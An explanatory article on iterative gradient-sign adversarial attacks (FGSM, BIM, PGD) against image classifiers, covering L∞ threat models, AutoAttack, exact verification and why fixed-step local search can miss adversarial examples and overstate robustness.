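# Iterative gradient-sign attacks (BIM and PGD) and where their local search fails

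## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a cat, an attacker adds a faint pattern that a person would hardly notice, and the network then labels the photograph a truck. Battista Biggio and others demonstrated the first gradient-based attacks of this kind in 2012 and 2013, and in 2014 Christian Szegedy and others showed that deep neural networks are vulnerable to them too.

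Researchers went on to propose many defences, and attacks that broke them. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, put the literature at more than 3,000 papers and complained that it was often unclear which defences made a model more robust and which only made the usual attacks fail. These attacks are local searches. They start at or near the original image, work out which small change raises the model's error, make that change and repeat, staying within a small permitted region. The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are the best-known examples. Such a search can miss an adversarial example that exists, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

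### The box around the image

A *threat model* specifies what the attacker knows and what they may change. Here the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights (the "white-box" setting), but may change the image only a little.

Take CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, or coordinates, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The usual perturbation budget is ε = 8/255. Image files store 256 brightness levels, so the attacker may move any coordinate up or down by at most 8 levels. In symbols, a changed image x′ is allowed if

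|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every coordinate i.

The L∞ norm of the perturbation is the largest change to any single coordinate. The inputs that satisfy the condition form a box in 3,072 dimensions that contains the original image. The attacker may change every coordinate by the full budget at once. If we count only whole brightness levels, each coordinate has up to 17 possible values, so the box holds up to about 10^3780 different images, too many to check one by one.

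The budget is set by convention. Croce and colleagues explain that researchers pick a value small enough that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the box. For ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, the usual value is 4/255. A robust model must withstand changes within the box, but this is far from all that robustness requires, since even a small rotation can easily move an image outside it.

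### Logits, cross-entropy and the margin

A classifier with K classes computes K scores, called *logits*, and picks the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Two quantities describe how well the network classifies an image whose true class is t. *Cross-entropy*, the usual training loss, is −log pₜ. It is near zero when the true class's probability pₜ is near one, and it grows as pₜ falls. The *margin* is the true class's logit zₜ minus the largest other logit. It is negative when a wrong class has the highest logit, which is the attacker's goal.

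The attacker also needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input: a list with one entry per coordinate, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that coordinate moves. Training uses gradients too, but those concern the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the image moves. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the input gradient of cross-entropy as

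∇CE = −(1 − pₜ) ∇zₜ + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Climbing this gradient pushes the true logit down and the wrong logits up, each wrong one in proportion to its current probability.

Suppose a classifier assigns a picture of a cat logits of 2, 1 and 0 for the classes cat, dog and frog. For simplicity, suppose also that the image has two coordinates instead of 3,072 and that the logits respond linearly. Raising the first coordinate by one unit changes the three logits by 3, −1 and 0, and raising the second changes them by −1, 2 and 1. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The formula then gives an input gradient of about (−1.25, 0.91), so lowering the first coordinate and raising the second increases the loss.

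| Change to the two coordinates | Logits (cat, dog, frog) | Probability of cat | Cross-entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.0 |
| −0.1, +0.1 | 1.6, 1.3, 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| −0.2, +0.2 | 1.2, 1.6, 0.2 | 0.35 | 1.05 | −0.4 |

With a budget of 0.1, the classifier is safe on this image because even the worst corner of the box leaves a margin of 0.3. With a budget of 0.2, the worst corner changes the output to "dog". The toy model is linear, so the gradient at the starting point is enough to find the worst corner. In a real network, the logits are nonlinear functions of the image, so a direction that raises the loss at the start may lower it farther along.

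### The attacker's problem

The attacker wants any image in the box with the wrong label. That is a yes-or-no condition, and it gives no hint of which way to move while the answer is still no. Attackers therefore replace it with a differentiable quantity, the surrogate loss L, and solve a constrained maximisation problem:

maximise L(x′) over all x′ in the box.

Cross-entropy is the common choice for L. Another is the negated margin, known as the Carlini–Wagner loss, which is positive only when the network errs. If the box contains such an error, the maximum of this loss over the box is positive. That maximum is hard to find because the loss has many local maxima over the box, and a local search uses only the slope at its current point.

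A loss landscape can be flat or sharp in two senses. In input space, flat means that the loss barely changes as the image moves while the weights stay fixed, which can stall an attack. In work on "flat minima", it means that the loss barely changes as the weights move while the data stay fixed. The two are closely related for a linear model, because a proportional change to the input has the same effect as a proportional change to the weights, but the link is weaker for deep networks. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) proved under simplifying assumptions that flatness in the weights of the network's last layer limits how fast the loss can grow close to an image, but not further away. They also measured that flatness along ten-step PGD attacks with ε = 8/255. Sharpness peaked as the image crossed the boundary between two classes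 and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept climbing. The attacks ended in broad flat regions where the network was confidently wrong, so a flat minimum is not evidence that the box is free of adversarial examples.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. A single misclassified point in the box of allowed perturbations disqualifies an image, so counting it as robust requires ruling out errors everywhere in the box.

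An attack can show that a network is vulnerable on a given image, but it can't prove that the network is robust there. Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack finds adversarial examples for 360 of those. Anyone can verify the 360 by running the network on them. For the other 540, we know only that this attack, with these settings, found nothing. The reported robust accuracy is therefore 54%, but the true figure may be lower. Any robust accuracy measured by an attack is an upper bound, and a weaker attack gives a looser one. A measured robust accuracy of 0% is exact, because the true figure can't be lower. For example, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports 0% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images.

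The looseness does more harm once researchers design models to do well on the test. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) pointed out that accuracy under a particular attack is only a proxy for worst-case accuracy, and that a model may improve on the proxy without improving in the worst case. They called such models obscured to the attack. They then used gradient-free optimisation methods as attacks and reduced the accuracy of several recently proposed defences to near zero.

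### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Because PGD gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, judging it requires a tighter bound. For large networks, the usual reference is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built from four attacks with fixed settings so that it needs no tuning for new models. The first attack is Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run for 100 steps to increase the cross-entropy loss. The second runs Auto-PGD with a different loss, a margin divided by the spread among the top logits, and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes per image. Each attack runs only on the images still classified correctly after the earlier attacks.

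Croce and Hein tested the AutoAttack ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it produced a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. This is good evidence that AutoAttack is stronger than the attacks researchers had been running by hand. It is still not exact. Three of its four attacks follow gradients, and Croce and Hein present it as a minimal test for new defences rather than the ultimate attack. So when PGD gives a higher robust accuracy than AutoAttack, the difference is a lower bound on PGD's error.

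RobustBench, the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, excludes three kinds of model on which standard attacks tend to fail for reasons unrelated to robustness: those whose input gradients are generally zero, those with random components, and those that run an optimisation loop each time they classify an image. AutoAttack flags results that may be unreliable, and if another attack yields a lower robust accuracy, the leaderboard lists it next to AutoAttack's. For the top CIFAR-10 entry in 2021, the two numbers were 66.58% and 66.56%, a difference of two images in 10,000.

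In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models across four RobustBench tracks as of July 2026. The CIFAR-10 track with ε = 8/255 had 98 of them, and their mean robust accuracy was 53.44%. The most robust of the 98 reached 75.28%, with 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images. These robust accuracies are also upper bounds on the models' true robust accuracy.

### Exact verification

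Only a proof can show that a box contains no adversarial example. Given enough time, a *complete verifier* returns either an adversarial example or such a proof for every image. An incomplete verifier uses a looser approximation of the network's possible outputs. It can prove some images robust but leaves others undecided, so it gives a lower bound on robust accuracy.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built a complete verifier for networks made of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. If we knew which side of zero each unit was on, the whole network would reduce to linear equations, and finding an adversarial example would be easy. The verifier treats the unknown sides as on-off variables. Say a unit has input x, output y and known bounds l ≤ x ≤ u, with l negative and u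 positive. Four inequalities and one switch a, equal to 0 or 1, describe it exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces y = 0, and a = 1 forces y = x. The box is also a set of linear inequalities. A solver then searches the box for a point where a wrong class has a higher logit than the true class. If it shows that no such point exists, the image is robust.

The running time depends mostly on how many units the box leaves undecided. In one small network of 4,804 units, trained to be easy to certify, about 121 were undecided on average, and checking an image took 3.5 seconds. A network of the same shape trained on PGD examples left about 546 undecided and took 136 seconds. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the number of undecided units. When the method finishes, though, it gives the exact robust accuracy. For the first network, which classifies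 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, Tjeng and colleagues found a robust accuracy of exactly 95.62% at ε = 0.1, where PGD had given 95.89%.

Verifiers have become much faster since then, but network size still limits them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks trained specifically for certification. At ε = 8/255, one of them has 57.19% ordinary accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy, and the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on another 1.34% of images. That would place the network's true robust accuracy between 35.49% and 36.83%, which is a narrow range, but the network is far less accurate than the RobustBench leaders. On a wider network at ε = 2/255, the verifier timed out on 14.33% of images. For vision transformers, a newer and more complicated design, the competition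 used cut-down models of two or three layers and a perturbation budget of only 1/255.

Even a proof of robustness may not hold when the network runs, because verifiers typically reason about exact real numbers while networks use rounded ones. An image very close to a class boundary can therefore be classified differently depending on the software that runs the network. Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition returned at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One of the competition's benchmarks is designed to catch such mistakes, using planted counterexamples that PGD has difficulty finding.

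## How BIM and PGD work, step by step

BIM and PGD repeat a simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the image in a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy derived FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) from the idea that neural networks behave much like linear functions. For a linear function, a simple formula gives the worst change in the box.

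### One step: FGSM

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the original image x, with one entry gᵢ per coordinate. After a small change δ, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The attacker wants to make this sum as large as possible while keeping every |δᵢ| ≤ ε. Each coordinate appears in only one term and has its own limit, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ without regard to the others. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. The whole solution is

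δ = ε · sign(g),

where the sign function gives +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The approximate loss rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). If the pixel range leaves less room, as for a coordinate already at 0.99, the attacker goes as far as the range allows. In the earlier example of the cat picture, the gradient was (−1.25, 0.91), so FGSM lowers the first coordinate and raises the second by the full budget.

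Small changes add up because there are so many of them. Suppose every gradient entry has the same size, m. FGSM then raises the approximate loss by εmn, where n is the number of coordinates. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 coordinates, so the increase is 3,072 times the effect of changing one. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical effect would be about √3072 ≈ 55 times that of one coordinate. This helps explain why random noise of the same size does far less harm.

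For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the worst point in the box exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25, a large budget that still leaves the digits readable. For a neural network, FGSM only approximates the worst point, but it still made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images.

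Goodfellow and colleagues also tried *adversarial training*, or training a network on images that an attack has altered. Training on FGSM images cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, but that is little evidence of robustness to stronger attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images with large budgets had no robustness to PGD, because FGSM produces a narrow set of perturbations and the networks had learned to handle only those.

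### Many small steps: BIM

FGSM relies on the slope at the original image, which may be a poor guide at the far corner of the box. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, proposed taking many small steps instead and computing a new gradient after each one. They named this the basic iterative method. It starts at x₀ = x and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ))),

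where xₖ is the whole image after k steps and α is the step size, which is normally smaller than ε. Each iteration runs the network on the current image, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to that image, takes the sign of every entry and moves every coordinate by α in that direction. The Clip function then brings back any coordinate that has left the box.

Clipping enforces the perturbation budget and the pixel range at once. A coordinate's lowest allowed value is the larger of xᵢ − ε and 0, and its highest is the smaller of xᵢ + ε and 1. With ε = 8/255, a coordinate that starts at 0.98 can take any value from about 0.949 to 1. If a step takes it to 1.01, clipping sets it to 1.

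In optimisation, *projection* means replacing a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. The nearest point in a box is easy to find, because each coordinate can be corrected separately. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, point out that Kurakin and colleagues' clipping formula is this projection. Clipping to the ε limits first and then to the pixel range gives the same result, because the original value satisfies both limits and the two ranges therefore overlap.

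Kurakin and colleagues measured brightness from 0 to 255 and set α = 1, so each step changed a coordinate by one level. They ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. They chose this rule by judgement, to give a coordinate enough steps to reach the edge of the box while keeping the amount of computation manageable. Every step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, whereas FGSM needs only one of each in total.

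### Random starts and restarts: PGD

Mądry and colleagues used the same iteration but started it at a random point in the box. They described it as projected gradient descent on the negative loss, which increases the loss. For CIFAR-10, they trained networks against attacks of seven steps, with each step changing a pixel by two brightness levels and the final image differing from the original by at most eight levels per pixel.

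BIM is deterministic, so running it twice on the same image gives the same result. Runs of PGD from different random points may end in different places, which makes *restarts* useful. The attacker runs PGD several times on each image and counts the image as broken if any run succeeds. This pseudocode covers both attacks:

```
attack(x, t, ε, α, N, R, random_start):
    low  = max(x − ε, 0)          (for every coordinate)
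    high = min(x + ε, 1)
    repeat R times:
        if random_start:  x' = random point between low and high
        else:             x' = x
        repeat N times:
            g  = gradient of L at x', for true class t
            x' = x' + α · sign(g)
            x' = min(max(x', low), high)
            if the network's label for x' is not t:
                return x'
    return "no adversarial example found"
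```

BIM uses a single run (R = 1) with no random start, while PGD uses a random start and one or more runs. The two attacks are otherwise identical when they use the same loss, step size and number of steps.

The stopping rule varies. The pseudocode stops as soon as the model mislabels the image. CleverHans, a widely used attack library, runs a fixed number of steps and returns the last image, so it loses an adversarial example if a later step restores the correct label. Foolbox, another attack library, has an option to stop at the first adversarial example, described in the *Gradient-based attacks* section of its documentation. In their study of the loss landscape, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD until the loss stopped rising.

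How much do the extra steps and restarts help? Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network with ε = 0.3 and steps of 0.01:

| Attack | Steps | Runs per image | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

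Evaluating with FGSM alone would have overstated this network's robust accuracy by at least 6.3 percentage points. With 40 steps of PGD, increasing the number of runs from one to 20 lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. The CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 56.1% of the images under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

A single random start may matter very little. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with seven steps and measured a robust accuracy of 43.2% from random starts and 43.27% from the original images, a difference of about seven images in 10,000. Randomness is useful mainly because it makes further runs worthwhile.

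### A worked example with two pixels

Take an image with two pixels, both at 0.5, a budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.04. Suppose raising the first pixel and lowering the second always increases the loss, so the gradient signs are (+, −) everywhere in the box. BIM's first step goes to (0.54, 0.46) and its second to (0.58, 0.42). The third would reach (0.62, 0.38), which is outside the box, so clipping puts it at (0.60, 0.40). FGSM reaches the same corner in one step, so when no sign changes, BIM's extra steps add computation without improving the result.

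Now suppose that the best direction for the second pixel depends on the first. Let u and v be the changes to the two pixels, and let the attack climb the negated margin, which is positive when the network errs:

−0.21 + 2u − 0.5v + 10uv.

Its gradient is (2 + 10v, 10u − 0.5). The first entry is positive throughout the box. The second is negative at the start but turns positive once u exceeds 0.05, which means once the first pixel has passed 0.55. BIM then takes this path:

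| Step | Image | Gradient signs there | Negated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | +, − | −0.210 |
| 1 | (0.54, 0.46) | +, − | −0.126 |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | +, + | −0.074 |
| 3 | (0.60, 0.46) | +, + | −0.030 |
| 4 | (0.60, 0.50) | +, + | −0.010 |
| 5 | (0.60, 0.54) | +, + | 0.010 |
| 6 | (0.60, 0.58) | +, + | 0.030 |
| 7 | (0.60, 0.60) | +, + | 0.040 |

FGSM uses only the gradient signs at the starting point and jumps to (0.60, 0.40). The negated margin there is −0.06, so the network still gives the right label and the attack fails. BIM begins in the same direction, but the new gradient after the second step reverses the second pixel's direction. BIM finds its first adversarial example at step 5 and reaches the worst corner of the box at step 7. If the attacker had stopped after three steps, BIM would also have failed, and the image would have counted as robust.

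### What the sign does

The sign function keeps the direction in which each coordinate should move but discards how strongly that coordinate affects the loss, so a coordinate with a gradient entry of 10⁻³⁰ moves as far as one with an entry of 1.

For a linear loss in an L∞ box, the sign of the gradient gives the best step. The box limits each coordinate separately, so even a coordinate with a tiny effect on the loss should move all the way to its limit. If the limit were instead on the perturbation's total length, the L2 norm, moving one coordinate further would leave less room for the others, so the attacker should move the influential ones most. As Chan (2020) explains in lecture notes, the best L2 step is the gradient divided by its own length, which keeps the proportions between the entries.

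Taking the sign also makes the attack independent of the loss's scale. Multiplying the loss by a million, or by 10⁻²⁰, leaves every sign unchanged, so the attack follows the same path. The same is true of replacing the loss with any function that always increases with it, because this multiplies the gradient by a positive number. With two classes, for example, cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−margin)), which rises as the margin falls. In exact arithmetic, an attack that climbs cross-entropy would therefore take the same steps as one that climbs the negated margin. With three or more classes, the gradients of the two losses can point in different directions.

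A small gradient therefore doesn't by itself stall BIM or PGD, but a coordinate stays where it is if its gradient entry is exactly zero, because the sign of zero is zero. This can happen to very small entries on a real computer, where sufficiently small numbers round to zero. Gradient entries with the wrong signs also hurt the attack, because it then takes full-size steps in the wrong direction.

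Raw gradient steps behave quite differently. They have the form

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · ∇L(xₖ)),

so the distance moved depends on the size of the gradient. For cross-entropy, that size varies greatly from image to image. In the formula for the input gradient given earlier, the true class has a weight of 1 − pₜ and the wrong classes have weights that add up to the same number. If the network is 99.99% sure of the right answer, all of these weights are at most 0.0001. A step size that suits an uncertain prediction will then barely move the image.

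*The Moat for AI*, a tutorial from the security research community AI Village, shows the problem in practice. Its attack with a plain gradient step failed, and the change to the images was barely visible. Some of the gradients had an L2 length of only 0.003. A change of that length, spread over the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 picture, would move a typical coordinate by about 0.00005, roughly a seventieth of one brightness level.

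A larger step size can compensate, at least on average. Yang and colleagues tuned the step size for both kinds of attack on each network they tested, trying values between 0.2ε and 2ε for the sign attack and from 1 to 30,000 and beyond for the raw-gradient attack. On one CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255, robust accuracy after seven steps was 44.54% under the tuned raw-gradient attack and 43.19% under the sign attack. By then, the sign attack had moved 86.9% of the pixel values to the edge of the box, while the raw-gradient attack had moved only 59.1% there and left many near their original values.

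So the sign isn't strictly necessary, and on a few networks the raw attack did slightly better. But the sign attack's advantage on other networks can be larger. With ε = 16/255, one network's accuracy was 14.19% under the sign attack and 19.11% under the raw one.

Yang and colleagues explain the sign's advantage with a theorem about networks with one hidden layer. The theorem gives an upper bound on how much the loss can rise in a step, and the bound grows with the size of the change to the image. This shows that a small change can't raise the loss much, but not that a large one will. Their improved attack suggests that success doesn't depend only on how many pixel values reach the edge. It keeps a second copy of the perturbation that it never clips, adds each raw gradient to that copy and clips only the version that it feeds to the network. A coordinate that many gradients have pushed past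 the edge therefore stays clipped until enough gradients push it back. This attack moved fewer pixel values to the edge than the sign attack did (70.6%) and still lowered the accuracy slightly further, to 42.88%. In a test with ε = 16/255, its advantage shrank as the attacks took more steps, up to 20. The gradient magnitudes that the sign discards are therefore somewhat useful, mostly when the attack is limited to a few steps.

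Tao and colleagues describe the sign step as a gradient step with a separate step size for each coordinate. Since sign(gᵢ) = gᵢ / |gᵢ| whenever gᵢ isn't zero, moving by α · sign(gᵢ) multiplies the gradient entry by α / |gᵢ|, which is larger for smaller entries. Mądry and colleagues explain that using the sign makes the step size easier to choose. An attacker knows in advance that a step of 2/255 will move every coordinate with a nonzero gradient by two brightness levels, and can work out how many steps it takes to cross the box. Fixed steps also cause problems, because they don't get smaller as the search nears a maximum.

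### One attack under several names

Researchers use the names BIM and PGD inconsistently. Mądry and colleagues called the multi-step version of FGSM "essentially" projected gradient descent, and their formula for it has no random start. Others call BIM "iterative FGSM" or I-FGSM. Tao and colleagues' version of I-FGSM divides the budget equally among T steps, so α = ε/T. It doesn't need to clip to the ε limits because it can't leave them, even if every step goes the same way.

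Software libraries and tutorials also differ in how they use the two names. CleverHans has a single class for both attacks, which runs BIM when the user turns off the random start. Foolbox has separate classes, and their default settings differ in more than the starting point. An older version also had a class for projected gradient descent "without random start", which is BIM by the usual definition. In a tutorial, Anish Athalye used the name projected gradient descent for an attack that steps along the raw gradient instead of its sign.

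| Source | Name | Start | Default or stated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | basic iterative method | original image | one brightness level; 10 steps for ε = 8 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | PGD | random | two brightness levels; 7 steps for ε = 8 |
| Tao and colleagues | I-FGSM | original image | ε/T; T steps |
| Foolbox | BIM | original image | 0.2ε; 10 steps |
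| Foolbox | PGD | random | ε/30; 40 steps |
| CleverHans | PGD | random | 0.05; 10 steps for ε = 0.3 |
| Athalye | projected gradient descent | original image | raw gradient times 0.1; 100 steps for ε = 2/255 |

If the two Foolbox attacks give different results with their default settings, the user can't tell whether the random start, the step size or the number of steps is responsible. CleverHans has another default that could mislead an evaluation. If the user doesn't supply the true label, the attack pushes the image away from the network's current label. When that label is already wrong, the attack may push the image back towards the right one.

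Some published formulas for these attacks contain errors. The PGD formula in the paper by Mądry and colleagues takes the gradient at the original image x instead of the current one. If it were implemented as written, every step would go in the same direction, and an attack that started from the original image would end at the FGSM corner if it had enough steps. The FGSM formula in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) leaves out the sign, which makes it a raw gradient step. That is a different attack, which the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists separately as the fast gradient value method. Papernot and colleagues warn that high accuracy in a benchmark may come from a weak implementation of the attack. They ask researchers to report the library version and every setting they used,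 which is sensible because the name PGD specifies few of these details.

### The first results on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues tested the attacks on Inception v3, a Google image classifier, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the network's accuracy with the smallest budget, two brightness levels out of 255. Increasing the budget to 32 levels made little further difference. Beyond that, accuracy slowly fell to almost zero at 128 levels, where people could no longer recognise the images either. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports a similar plateau, with error rates of about 63% to 69% under FGSM for budgets from 2 to 32.

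BIM did better than FGSM for budgets below 48 levels, with less visible perturbations, but stopped improving at larger budgets. Kurakin and colleagues also tried a targeted version, the *least-likely class* method. It picks the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the original image, then takes steps that raise that probability. It uses the same step size and number of steps as BIM.

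The paper gives exact numbers for smaller samples, which the researchers had drawn for an experiment with printed and photographed images. Each cell shows the accuracy on 102 randomly chosen digital images before and after the attack, with a new sample for each cell:

| Budget (levels out of 255) | FGSM | BIM | Least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.6% → 35.3% | 74.5% → 28.4% | 75.5% → 20.6% |
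| 4 | 77.5% → 33.3% | 74.5% → 12.7% | 80.4% → 9.8% |
| 8 | 77.5% → 30.4% | 73.5% → 26.5% | 78.4% → 0.0% |
| 16 | 85.3% → 36.3% | 81.4% → 28.4% | 79.4% → 1.0% |

With 102 images, each number is uncertain by several percentage points. Even so, BIM's results can't reflect the network's true robustness. A larger box contains every image in a smaller one, so on the same images robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same as the budget grows. Under BIM it rose from 12.7% at four levels to 28.4% at 16. Some of that rise may come from the different samples, but the least-likely class results suggest that the search failed. At eight levels, BIM left about a quarter of its sample correctly classified, while the targeted version left none of its own. So most of the images that survived BIM were probably vulnerable, and an attack with the same budget, step size and number of steps could have found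 the adversarial examples by using a different loss.

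## Fixed steps: falling short, oscillating and cycling

The fixed step size of BIM and PGD can make them miss an adversarial example even if every gradient is correct and the loss has a single peak. The search may end before it has crossed the box if the steps are too small, or keep jumping over the best point if they are too large.

### Too little reach

In N steps of size α, a coordinate can move by at most αN. A search that starts at the original image therefore needs αN ≥ ε to reach the edge of the box. From a random start, a coordinate may begin at one edge and have its best value at the other, so it may need αN ≥ 2ε. A coordinate that changes direction needs more. In the earlier two-pixel example, the second pixel went down by 0.08 and then up by 0.18, so it travelled 0.26 with a budget of 0.1.

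Common settings leave little or no spare reach. The version of I-FGSM that Tao and colleagues describe, with α = ε/T, has a reach of exactly ε, so one step in the wrong direction leaves a coordinate 2ε/T short of the edge. Mądry and colleagues' seven steps of two brightness levels cover 14 levels, but their box is 16 levels wide. Foolbox's default for PGD, 40 steps of ε/30, covers 1.33ε, so with a uniformly random start, about a third of the coordinates begin too far from any given edge to reach it. The limited reach weakens the attack, but it can still succeed because many adversarial examples lie well inside the box.

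Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran into this problem with cybersecurity data. They trained a small neural network to recognise malicious network traffic from 43 numeric features, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. They attacked it with budgets from 0 to 0.30 and averaged the accuracy over all budgets to get a "robustness index". Ten steps of PGD with α = 0.01 gave an index of 0.733, while FGSM gave 0.692. PGD, usually the stronger attack, had done less damage. Reviewers asked why, so Rajhans and Khawarey tried five step sizes on the full test set:

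| Attack | Step size | Farthest a feature can move | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε | ε | 0.713 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

A lower index means a stronger attack. PGD became stronger than FGSM at α = 0.05, the smallest tested step size at which ten steps can cover the largest budget.

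Rajhans and Khawarey instead argue that clipping keeps the search from reaching the edge, and that the effect is specific to tabular data scaled in this way. But clipping puts any coordinate that overshoots exactly on the edge. Ten steps of α = 0.01 cover at most 0.10, not the 0.30 their explanation gives, so a search from the original record couldn't reach the edge for six of the ten budgets, whereas FGSM always could. The same would happen with images. They recommend setting α to ε divided by the number of steps for each budget, which is just enough to reach the edge, but only if no coordinate ever reverses direction.

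### Overshooting the peak

Larger steps solve the problem of reach but create another. Suppose the loss depends on the change δ to a single pixel and equals

−|δ − 0.03|,

which has its peak at δ = 0.03. With α = 0.02 and a start at 0, the search goes to 0.02 and then, since the slope is still positive, to 0.04. There the slope is negative, so it goes back to 0.02. It then alternates between 0.02 and 0.04 for ever. If only values between 0.025 and 0.035 change the label, the attack fails no matter how many steps it takes, although every gradient pointed towards the peak. A step half as large, taken from either point, would have landed on it.

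This loss is *concave*, which means that a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. Concave functions are the easy case for maximisation, since every local maximum is also the highest point overall. A signed search can also oscillate when the peak has no sharp corner. *On Faster Convergence of Scaled Sign Gradient Descent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a smooth example, minimising x₁² + x₂². If both coordinates start at α/2, the first signed step takes both to −α/2, the next takes them back, and the cycle repeats for ever. Minimising this function is the same as maximising its negative, which is smooth and concave, so this signed search never reaches the maximum there either.

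Raw gradient steps with a small enough α converge on this function because the gradient shrinks near the optimum, and the steps shrink with it. The sign function discards the gradient's size. Li and colleagues restore it by multiplying each signed step by the sum of the absolute gradient entries. They prove that, under certain conditions on the function and the step size, the remaining gap shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. Tao and colleagues instead scale each coordinate by its past gradients and divide the step size by √t at step t. In the one-pixel example, the steps would be 0.02, 0.014, 0.012 and so on, and the search would approach 0.03.

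The error in a single pixel is at most one step, but an image has thousands of coordinates, and small errors add up just as small perturbations do. If 3,072 coordinates each contributed a loss like the one above and each ended 0.01 from its peak, the total loss would be about 31 below its maximum.

Shrinking the steps doesn't always help, because the signs can point in an unhelpful direction. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (2019) contains a two-dimensional example of this. A concave version of it, with changes u and v to two pixels, is

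−|u − v| − 0.1|u + v|.

The peak is at u = v = 0, and a narrow ridge along the line u = v rises gently towards it. Suppose u + v is positive. The gradient is then (−1.1, 0.9) where u is larger than v, and (0.9, −1.1) where u is smaller. Its two components have opposite signs on both sides of the ridge, so a signed step raises one pixel and lowers the other by the same amount. Whatever the step size, the search crosses back and forth over the ridge without changing u + v, unless it lands exactly on the ridge, where the gradient is undefined. Raw gradient steps avoid this problem because the gradients from the two sides add up to (−0.2, −0.2), which points along the ridge to the peak.

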